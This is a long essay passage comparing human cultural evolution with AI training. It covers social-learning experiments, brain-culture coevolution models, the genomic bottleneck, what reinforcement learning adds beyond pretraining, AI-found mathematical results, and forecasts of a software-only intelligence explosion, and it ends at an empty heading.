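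In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved at about the same rate. Most theories were wrong or covered only one of the two principles. Students who inherited a theory about one principle mostly tried designs that fitted it, and they came to understand that principle better and the other one worse.

The experiment shows that improvement does not require understanding, but it doesn't show that culture is more effective than long practice, because nobody worked alone for 25 attempts. The students also had sensible hunches about where to put the weights rather than choosing designs at random, so some of the improvement came from individual learning. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* adds that people who have studied physics at school are poor stand-ins for early humans, who had to find materials,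 make a bow and track an animal.

Understanding can help more than it did in Lille. It sped up improvement in another experiment in the same framework, according to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*. Understanding should matter most when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of manioc, a root that people prepare by following traditional steps whose purpose they do not know. The recipe works until an ingredient or a tool is missing, when a cook who knew the reason for each step could adapt it.

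### Choosing whom to copy

*Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger experiment, with 3,450 people, on a task where the technique is an explicit procedure. Each person saw six pictures with a hidden order. When a person compared two pictures, the pictures swapped places if they were in the wrong order. People earned more for finding the order with fewer comparisons.

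Two procedures became common, both already known to computer scientists. Selection sort compares the first picture with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on, always taking 15 comparisons. Gnome sort moves a picture to the left until it fails to swap with its neighbour, then returns to where that run began and continues with the next picture. It takes between 5 and 15 comparisons, and about 11 on average from a random starting order. Gnome sort is more efficient but harder to learn, because the next step depends on the result of the last comparison and the solver has to remember where each run began.

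The 150 people in the first generation worked alone, and 26 of them used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. Each of the next eleven generations learned from the one before it. In ten populations, people could see how well possible teachers had scored and choose among them, while in ten others the scores were hidden.

| | Scores hidden | Scores visible |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the last four generations (maximum 1) | 0.43 | 0.51 |
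| Procedure that usually took over | Selection sort, in 9 of 10 populations | Gnome sort, in 8 of 10 populations |

People working alone in the first generation averaged 0.33. Thompson and colleagues also had some people practise alone for 52 rounds, the total for four generations. These people did better than the populations with hidden scores but worse than those with visible scores, so copying beat long practice only when people could tell whom to copy.

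About 65% of the people who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. Gnome sort still survived because so many people chose to learn from those who used it. A follow-up found that demonstrations preserved complex procedures better than written descriptions did.

Culture in this experiment preserved and spread a good procedure, but individuals had to discover it first. It therefore helped the average person a lot, because 87% of people had not found gnome sort alone, but it helped the 20 who had found it much less. As with the figures for old and new chess engines, the size of culture's contribution depends on which people or systems one compares. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, reports that techniques accumulate more readily when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger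 or partly connected.

### How brains and culture may have grown together

If culture is so useful, it is puzzling that other animals have so little of it. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) used a computer simulation to find out when culture begins to grow rapidly. The simulation started with 50 groups of ten individuals and ran for 200,000 generations, which corresponds to the five or six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

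Each individual inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn from others rather than alone. It then acquires useful knowledge, up to the limit its brain can hold. Its chance of dying before it reproduces is

*d* = (*b*²/10,000) × e^(−λ*a*/*b*)

- *b* is brain size, on a scale where an empty brain of size 100 is always fatal.
- *a* is the amount of knowledge, which cannot exceed *b*.
- λ is how much knowledge helps survival in that environment.

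With λ = 1, an individual with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% chance of dying, and one with a full brain of that size has a 9% chance. If a mutation raises brain size to 60 but there is still only enough knowledge to fill 50, the risk rises from 9% to 16%, so extra capacity is a burden until there is knowledge to fill it. Knowledge also raises an individual's chance of having children and allows the group to grow.

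How much an individual learns alone depends on its brain size. An individual that learns from others gets roughly a fraction τ of what its teacher knows. If nobody discovered anything new, a τ of 0.75 would leave 24% of the original knowledge after five generations, and a τ of 0.95 would leave 77%.

When individuals copy each other accurately enough, increases in brain size lead to further increases. Larger brains hold more knowledge, which supports larger groups, and larger groups give learners more to copy. This favours individuals who are better at learning from others and have room for what they learn, so brains evolve to be even larger. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted knowledge as cumulative when an average individual had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring that much alone.

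This take-off was rare. Copying had to be almost perfect when the simulation started with individuals who all learned alone, but a copying accuracy (τ) above about 0.85 was enough under many conditions when it started with individuals who all learned from others. Knowledge also had to bring large benefits, and ancestors had to be good at learning alone, because otherwise there was little worth copying. But if they were too good at it, learning from others spread less easily.

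Among simulated species that relied on social learning, brain size correlated with group size at 0.72. In real primates, the correlation is between 0.48 and 0.61. The match is encouraging, but the model assumes that larger brains hold more knowledge and that knowledge supports larger groups. It shows that the feedback could have happened, but other explanations might produce the same correlations. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that almost any mentally demanding skill could drive such a process if people learn it from others and it helps them reproduce.

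In a newer simulation, reported in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, selection for social learning is strongest at intermediate mental capacity and weaker above it. This conflicts with earlier work on the role of capacity and would mean that larger brains do not always lead to more culture.

If Muthukrishna and colleagues are right, deciding whether brains or culture made humans capable raises the same problem as ranking hardware and software. Large brains and the accumulated knowledge they held were each of little use without the other.

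### Ways of thinking as cultural inheritance

These models treat culture as a stock of knowledge that an inherited brain learns. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that people also inherit from culture some of the mental processes that use this knowledge. In Hanson's terms, part of the mind's architecture would then be learned content.

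Heyes's clearest example is reading. Skilled readers have brain mechanisms specialised for turning print into language. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for those mechanisms to have evolved genetically, so each child builds them through lessons and practice. She thinks imitation, language and understanding other minds develop in a similar way.

On her account, genes supply a starter kit that differs from a chimpanzee's only in small ways. It makes people more tolerant of one another, directs babies' attention to faces and voices, and strengthens general abilities to learn and to control impulses. Newborns turn their heads further to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than to follow the same blobs upside down. These tendencies put children close to people they can learn from, and children acquire the rest of their abilities through ordinary learning.

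*The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* summarises Heyes's explanation of imitation, which many psychologists had thought too complex to arise without a special inborn mechanism. She proposes that simple learning links the sight of a movement with the command that produces it. A baby who watches her own hand as she closes it could form such a link, and seeing someone else's hand close could then trigger the same command. *The cultural evolution of teaching* applies the idea to teaching, which children might assemble from older abilities, such as spotting the difference between a beginner's attempt and an expert's.

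Heyes decides between genes and learning by asking whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to explain an ability. Genes must have supplied any information that is missing. If none is missing, learning is a possible explanation, and evidence that the ability varies with a group's customs points to culture.

*Cognitive gadgets: A provocative but flawed manifesto* (2019), a commentary on Heyes's book, accuses her of choosing evidence selectively and applying a double standard to it. The dispute is partly about twin studies of the heritability of imitation and of understanding other minds. These studies may show that genes affect how well people do these things, but they cannot settle where the abilities came from. Differences in reading skill are also partly heritable, although nobody thinks reading evolved genetically. When every child gets similar lessons, most of the remaining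 differences in skill can be genetic.

Reading is an imperfect model for spoken language, however, because people have probably been talking for far longer than they have been writing, which gave natural selection time to favour children who learned to talk easily. Deaf children in Nicaragua created their own language, which also suggests that genes contribute something specific to language. Heyes does not reach a firm conclusion about language. Her argument that culture can build new mental mechanisms is stronger than her account of how many of them it built.

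### The genomic bottleneck

The size of the genome limits how much information genes could have supplied. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 150 trillion connections would fill 25,000 genomes. Specifying which of the brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would fill more than 900,000 genomes. Neuroscientists call this limit the genomic bottleneck.

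Genes must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of its connections. A rule such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type" can produce billions of connections from very little information. These compact rules must be able to produce circuits that already work at birth as well as circuits that need to learn, because animals are born with complicated abilities. A foal, for example, can stand within an hour or so of birth.

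Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and his colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks. They gave each unit in a large network a short label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of any two units and produced the weight of the connection between them. The researchers trained the small network to generate a large one that did its task well from the start. They compressed several standard designs by orders of magnitude, and some of the resulting networks performed almost as well before any training of their own as fully trained ones.

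For harder tasks, the networks that came through the bottleneck also adapted better to new tasks. Zador's group thinks the limit forces the small network to keep general patterns and drop details that matter only for one task. The memory experiments by Morris and colleagues are consistent with this, since their models began to generalise once they had no more room to memorise. The bottleneck experiments show how much ability a short description can carry. But Zador's group trained its networks with ordinary machine-learning methods, so the results give little evidence of how evolution would find that description.

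Downloading a trained model copies every weight exactly, and the weights can hold far more than a genome. Even at four bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up nearly 1,900 times as much space as the human genome. A mother passes on half her genes but none of the connections her brain has formed since birth, so her child has to learn French or carpentry from the beginning. Heyes imagines a "reading chip" that adults could implant in a child's brain in place of lessons. Nobody can do that with people, but installing a copy of a trained model is very similar. The copy includes the original's mistakes as well as its skills, because no size limit forces it to keep only the useful general patterns.

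### Four comparisons between people and AI

Arguments from human evolution to AI depend on which parts of human evolution correspond to which parts of AI, and each part has at least two possible counterparts.

| In people | One mapping | A rival mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Source code, which sets the design and the learning rule | Initial weights, which already contain some ability |
| Brain | Hardware | Hardware and weights together |
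| Learning over a lifetime | Training | What a finished model picks up while in use |
| Culture | Training data | Weights that one model passes to another |

Like source code, the genome is small and generates something much larger. But microgpt's code starts from random weights, while newborns already prefer faces. Zador's small network is a better match for the genome than either candidate, because it is a short program that produces useful initial weights.

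How efficient AI looks depends on whether the genome is compared to source code or to initial weights. If the genome is only source code, pretraining corresponds to childhood, and models compare badly with children, who learn from far fewer words. If the genome supplies good initial weights, pretraining also has to replace part of evolution, and it would be fairer to compare the child with a pretrained model learning something new. This defence is limited, because the genome is too small to hold anything like the factual knowledge that a large model gains in pretraining.

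The brain is like hardware in its energy use and fixed size, but learning changes the physical connections between its nerve cells, so there is no separate file of weights to move to another brain. With AI, a developer can keep the weights and replace the chips. Because the brain doesn't separate the two, evidence that larger brains helped our ancestors could support the case for faster chips, larger models or both.

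A child's learning resembles training because it makes lasting changes. It also resembles a model's use of its input, because children act on what they have just learned while still learning. In a language model, training and use usually happen at different times. The model can follow a new rule that a user explains, but its weights stay the same, so the rule is gone in the next conversation unless someone saves it in a note or trains the model on it.

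Culture is most like training data. Children see what other people do and say and have to work out the skill for themselves, as a model does with text. Culture also closely resembles distillation, since a teacher who demonstrates a procedure produces examples for a learner. Copying weights is different because it skips the learning. In Muthukrishna's model, copying would have a transmission fidelity (τ) of 1, far higher than any school achieves.

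Copying weights works only if the new model can use them, as Kimi K3.1 Pro could use K3's. A developer who adopts an entirely new architecture usually has to start again from data, much as each human generation does. AI developers can therefore pass on capability through either weights or data, so neither mapping for culture is wrong.

### Has AI already made the human leap?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope uses these differences to argue against a popular forecast. According to that forecast, evolution slowly improved brains until they crossed some threshold and human abilities exploded, and AI may do the same. Pope attributes the explosion to culture. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information to later generations. Once people could pass on even a small part of what they learned, knowledge began to accumulate.

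He estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture would still change about 100,000 times faster than genes.

Culture is surely faster, but the figure means little. The calculation treats one update in a brain as equal to a generation of natural selection across a whole population. It also counts everything that people pass on, most of which their parents already knew. If every generation learned and taught the same things, the calculation would give the same speed even though culture would not advance at all. The rate of progress depends on new discoveries and on whether people keep the good ones, as the sorting experiment showed.

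Pope then argues that no comparable gain is available to AI. A developer who worked like evolution would train millions of small models, delete them all, make one slight change to the design and start again. Real developers put most of a training budget into one large model, which starts learning from the human record immediately.

Developers throw away some work when they train a new model from scratch, but Pope thinks that reusing it would bring only a modest gain, because each generation of models uses so much more compute than the last. Historical estimates of growth rates support this view. If the largest training run grows 4.1-fold every year, all earlier yearly runs together amount to about a third of the newest one. If it grows only 1.7-fold a year, which is roughly the most that Anthropic's statement allows for many of its models since GPT-4, they amount to 1.4 times the newest.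 Perfect reuse would then multiply the available compute by 2.4, which would be valuable but far less than a factor of 100,000.

This part of the argument is sound. If the human leap came from ending an enormous waste of learning, and AI developers never had that waste, they cannot repeat the leap by ending it. This does not rule out other large gains.

One critic doubts that the waste Pope describes was ever so complete. Parents of many species teach their young or let them imitate, and about 10% of the cells in two areas of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees the same action. The critic argues that such a large opportunity should not have gone unused for so long. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports that bees learned from trained bees how to open a two-step puzzle box that they could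 not work out by themselves.

A reader defended Pope by restating his point as the claim that other animals may pass on some of what they learn but do not keep improving it. Bridges and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because people had trained the first bees. But if that is right, the ability to pass on knowledge does not fully explain the human leap, and something else must have let improvements build up. It could have been more accurate copying (as in Muthukrishna's simulation), language, or larger groups.

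The critic suggests that culture was a new kind of evolution, in which ideas competed and spread through many brains at once and led to the use of fire, symbols and trade. Modern people's talent for learning from others is weak evidence about how this started, because thousands of generations of life with culture have since changed our genes. Similarly, chihuahuas are much friendlier than wolves, but they don't exist because of a latent friendliness in wolves.

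If the cause of the human leap is unknown, nobody can be sure that AI has already had the equivalent. This weakens the forecast Pope attacks just as much, since forecasters cannot say that AI will cross the same threshold without knowing what caused the leap in humans. Evidence about AI itself, such as scaling laws and experiments with new architectures, is a better guide to both questions.

Even if Pope is right about the past, AI could still gain much from a better learning algorithm. The critic points out that GPT-4, unlike a person, forgets a newly taught fact by the next conversation. Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would be a larger improvement than fixing this would. Pope answers that better brains brought our ancestors only gradual gains until culture began to accumulate. But those ancestors had little culture to learn from, whereas a better algorithm invented today could start with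 the whole written record and existing chips. Human history contains no example of a new kind of mind starting with so much to learn from, and it cannot show whether such an algorithm exists.

Another writer takes Muthukrishna's simulation as a forecast for AI. Individuals in the simulation had to become fairly good at learning alone before learning from others took off. AI might likewise progress slowly until it learns well enough alone, then very fast once systems can learn from one another. But the threshold in the simulation depends on the resources needed to grow a brain, the number of children and the size of groups, none of which has an obvious counterpart in AI. Language models have also developed in the opposite order, starting with the accumulated knowledge of others and only later getting extensive practice at learning by trial and error, through reinforcement learning.

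## What current training techniques add to the human material they learn from

Language models learn first from human writing, so they might only pass on techniques that people already had. Pretraining and training on expert examples resemble how people inherit culture, while reinforcement learning is closer to individual practice. Whether models also find new techniques depends largely on what reinforcement learning adds.

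### What each stage teaches

Pretraining teaches techniques that appear in the written record. Suppose a textbook solution contains the line *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0, followed by (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) = 0. A model that can factorise gives the second line a high probability, while one that can't spreads the probability over many possible lines. Lowering the loss on millions of such passages therefore favours weights that let the model factorise. The model may develop its own method, as Claude did with addition, but it is always trained to predict a line that somebody wrote.

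People leave a lot out of what they write. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medal winner, wrote in an August 2026 blog post that mathematicians publish "tidied up proofs" and hardly ever mention the approaches they abandoned (summarised in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*). A model can learn many methods from such papers but little about when to give up on one. Gowers calls the sense of when to give up a "nose" and thinks models still lack it.

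Training on expert examples applies the pretraining algorithm to selected text. It raises the probability of each token the experts wrote, so it can teach the model techniques it would never have tried. But it does not reward solutions better than the experts'.

Reinforcement learning needs only a problem and a way to score the attempts. Take the question of what remainder 2¹⁰⁰ leaves when divided by 7. There is a short solution. Since 2³ is 8, which leaves 1, the remainders repeat every three powers, and 2¹⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 2¹, which is 2. One training step could go as follows:

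1. The model writes eight attempts, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities. Two attempts find the cycle and answer 2. The other six multiply out the powers, make a slip and get something else.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The average reward is 0.25.
3. The program subtracts this average, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
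4. Training moves the weights in the direction given by the average, over the eight attempts, of

(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) × ∇ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ)

- *y*ᵢ is an attempt, and *p*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave it.
- *r*ᵢ is its reward, and *r̄* is the average reward.
- ∇ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the attempt more likely.

Suppose a single weight *w* determined which of the two methods the model used, and the model looked for the cycle with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). A step of size 1 would raise that probability from 25% to about 29%. The next eight attempts would probably contain more successes, and the model would keep using the method more often.

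No one had to show the model the cycle, but the model had to find it at least once. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change. If the model uses a method correctly once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time.

RL therefore strengthens things the model already does occasionally, but what the model does occasionally changes during training. Suppose a hard problem takes three separate moves and the model makes each of them 1% of the time. It will make all three in about one attempt in a million. If training on easier problems first raises each move to 50%, one attempt in eight will contain all three, and RL can start to reinforce those attempts.

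### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of RL, so comparing models with the same loss gives a rough idea of what the later stages add. Kaplan made this comparison in December 2026, and the losses and scores below are his, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

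| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The Claude models are not better predictors than OpenAI's. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that only the trends in loss are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own code. The scores agree well with outside measurements. Epoch AI's own version of the index puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

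OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's pretrained model, so pretraining can't explain the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The gap is large given that, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

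The figures hardly allow a more precise estimate of RL's contribution than "much", because developers also changed the expert examples they trained on, and reasoning models use more computation per answer. RL taught the models to use that computation well, but the training would have helped less without the extra computation.

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Better pretraining helped, since GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but it helped less than the later training of o1 and o3 did.

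The pattern continued in 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had nearly equal losses, 0.250 and 0.248, but their scores were 169.9 and 174.6. Over the longer period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 and the score rose by 39 points. These numbers don't show how much of that rise came from pretraining and how much from RL.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the many methods developers use are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan's figures are consistent with this view. The scores would look the same whether RL created o3's ability or made usable an ability that GPT-4o's pretrained model mostly had already.

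### Does RL create ability or bring it out?

To test whether reinforcement learning (RL) creates ability or only makes existing ability more reliable, researchers have compared RL-trained models with their pretrained base models on pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If RL creates ability, the trained model should stay ahead however large *k* is, whereas the base model should catch up as *k* grows if RL only improves reliability.

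In a hypothetical example, a model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each problem on a test before RL. After RL, it has an 80% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 40%, but with enough attempts at each problem, the model would be expected to solve more of the test before RL than after.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Before RL | After RL |
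|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found such a crossover in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which tested several families of models and several RL algorithms on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better than their base models when *k* was small, but worse when *k* was large. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what these RL methods can achieve, whereas distillation can teach a model new patterns of reasoning.

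RL can make a model fail on problems the base model could solve. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so making some attempts more likely makes others less likely. In the 2¹⁰⁰ example, training also makes the model less likely to multiply things out, which might be the right method for another problem.

Whether the base model "could already do it" depends on how many attempts we allow, because a language model gives every text some probability. An untrained model with 100,000 possible tokens would write any particular 1,000-token proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and nobody would say that it could already prove the theorem. Allowing a thousand attempts is reasonable when a computer can check the answers and keep a correct one. Without such a check, a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts is useless, and training that raises this to nine times in ten gives it an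 ability it did not have in practice.

Lucky guesses may also raise base models' scores. On a test whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer. Guessing is less likely to explain results in programming, where a solution has to pass tests, and Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern there.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) replies more directly to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. It argues that RL can take a model beyond its base model if developers choose the training problems according to a curriculum. A curriculum orders problems by difficulty, so that the model learns separate moves before it has to combine them. The paper cites Amani and colleagues, who show the model part of a worked solution and adapt how much they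 reveal. Another cited method gives extra weight to successes that had a low probability under the model, which should counteract the loss of variety.

The 2025 result therefore seems to hold for the training that Yue and colleagues examined, but not for RL in general. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, so it had no human ability for RL to bring out. Developers also do far more RL now than most did in early 2025, and 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's article mentions thousands of RL environments at Anthropic alone. No company has published a convincing test, which would involve giving a leading model's base model many thousands of attempts at each problem that the leading model has solved after RL.

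### New mathematics

Benchmarks are poor evidence of new techniques because their answers, or answers to similar questions, may be in the training data. Open problems avoid this because nobody had written down a solution, but a new solution can still consist entirely of old techniques.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, which Gowers called "extraordinarily impressive". But he noticed that the most celebrated results were nearly all counterexamples, single objects that break a general rule. He lists eight ways to look for a counterexample, and four of them, including checking standard examples and picking an object at random, work better with broad knowledge and huge numbers of attempts. He also wrote that experts tend to be amazed at first, then find that the approach was not especially novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small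 hint. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* similarly divides AI's mathematical advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was much larger, with papers on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so the early pattern did not last, at least by number. Of the 372, 42% also have a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

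The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own methods in OpenAI's solutions to two problems where it had not been used before. The method, which he had already used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with a related object from another field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative" and writes that the two problems "could not be farther apart".

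This isn't necessarily a lesser achievement than what mathematicians do. Sauer repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Another contributor, Henry Wilton, objects that the models learned to reason by copying work that mathematicians had made available for free.

Some of the new results seem to go further. Dana Moshkovitz worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she said that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction. Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects the "clever new ideas" in the papers to lead to further discoveries once people understand them.

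In August, Gowers had said he would accept that models can find new methods once one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points can be chosen from a certain kind of grid without forming a line. That solution used a method unlike anything he had considered trying. The Unique Games proof is a good candidate by Moshkovitz's description, but surprise depends on what the reader knows, and it is hard to show that the training data contains no similar idea.

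### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, every point moves except those on its axis. The axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation, meaning a line, plane or larger flat space through the centre that the transformation maps into itself. Every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space with two or more dimensions has one if the coordinates can be complex numbers.

Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether this also holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. A point in such a space is an infinite list of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The transformation, or operator, may not stretch any point by more than some fixed factor. The subspace must be closed, meaning that points inside it cannot converge to a point outside, and it cannot be just the zero point or the whole space.

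Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) tells the history of the invariant subspace problem. In 1973 Victor Lomonosov proved that a large class of operators have invariant subspaces. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without any on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that every operator on a Hilbert space has one, but withdrew it after a gap came to light within days. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each published an argument for the same conclusion. That conclusion turned out to be false, because at least one operator on a Hilbert space has no invariant subspace.

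On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper that an internal Claude model had signed as its author. The paper builds an operator with no invariant subspace of the required kind:

1. Claude starts with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that give zero if one applies them enough times. An example is a shift, which moves each number in a list along by one place and drops the last.
2. It extends each operator to a larger space by adding copies of a block, and links the copies through small changes to the operator.
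3. The changes are small enough for the sequence of operators to converge to a single operator on the infinite-dimensional space.
4. Claude then supposes that this operator does have an invariant subspace, and derives a contradiction.

Part of the idea came from a construction in one of OpenAI's October results, which Claude read on 5 November while working on the problem. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which are invariant under the operator and every operator that commutes with it (the two give the same result in either order). Ruling these out is easier than ruling out all invariant subspaces, because an operator with no hyperinvariant subspaces may still have ordinary invariant ones. Claude had its proof by 14 November.

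*5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) describes the result as a borrowed plan with a new mechanism. Claude kept the idea of building the operator from blocks but found another way for them to interact. OpenAI had kept the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. A projection *P* maps the whole space onto one part of it. If *P* commutes with the operator *T*, then *T*(*Px*) = *P*(*Tx*), so *T* maps every point in that part to a point in the same part, which makes the part an invariant subspace. OpenAI's problem allowed such a subspace, but Claude's harder problem required avoiding one. The new mechanism was essential to the result because linking the blocks with small changes removed the projections.

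The proof also shows why "counterexample" can be a misleading label. Schneier on Security notes that AI's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem, was hard to find but quick to check. But nobody can check Claude's operator by trying subspaces one by one, because there are infinitely many. Most of the achievement is a general proof that all of them fail.

Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and helped improve the wording, and the company published a Lean version. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that independent checkers rebuilt that version and ran it through three separate proof-checking programs, all of which accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces.

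The case is less informative about which training stage produced the model's ability. Anthropic has not said how the internal model learned mathematics or what its base model could have done, and the model had days of computing time and a rival's paper to read. The case is still cleaner evidence than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician announced in November. According to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he says he solved the problem with Claude's help, so some of the ideas may have been his.

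### What people have learned from AlphaZero

If RL finds techniques that people did not have, people should be able to learn them. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in chess using AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero.

The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero's search chose one line of play over a clearly worse one. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger along the better line, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of the network chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it, and new if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

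Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that involved these concepts. They then studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's moves, without explanation in words. All four did better on a final set of unfamiliar positions than they had at the start. Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. But AlphaZero learned without human games to copy, so whatever the grandmasters learned from its moves came from its own practice.

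In mathematics, people can learn directly from written proofs. Within days of Claude's paper, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of its coupled blocks. He wrote it for human readers, but later models can also train on it, which would add a technique found by a model to their training material.

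## What the answer implies for the pace and control of AI

A model that can find a new technique in mathematics may also be able to find one in AI research. How much that would speed up AI progress depends on where AI's abilities come from. If they come mainly from compute, progress can be only as fast as companies add chips, and governments can slow it by controlling chips. If they come mainly from training data, progress depends on the supply of good examples, and the weights need guarding because they contain what the model learned from those examples. If algorithms matter most, AI systems that do research could improve their successors using existing chips.

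### A software-only intelligence explosion

Forecasters call the algorithmic possibility a software-only intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers while the number of chips stays the same. Better algorithms let those chips run more, or more capable, AI researchers, who then find the next improvements sooner. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Davidson describes the balance between these effects with a ratio:

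*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In a simple model, AI systems do research at a rate proportional to their efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up only if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes about four and the one after that three. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing.

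People estimate *r* from past progress, and their estimates will be too high if past improvements became more valuable as compute grew. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, mixture-of-experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold at 10²⁵. A company that discovers it and then makes its training runs much larger will record a large gain. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from the same discovery.

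Davidson accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare their new algorithms with ones only a few months old, and training compute grows little in that time. In his example of a yearly comparison, holding compute constant reduced the measured gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. That is a reduction of about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, and it lowers *r* by the same proportion. An estimate of 1.5 would become 1.1, but an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1.

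Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that larger training runs may allow improvements that nobody can detect at today's scale. If AI systems took over research when training runs used 10³² FLOP, they might find many useful algorithms that would not help at 10²⁷ FLOP.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

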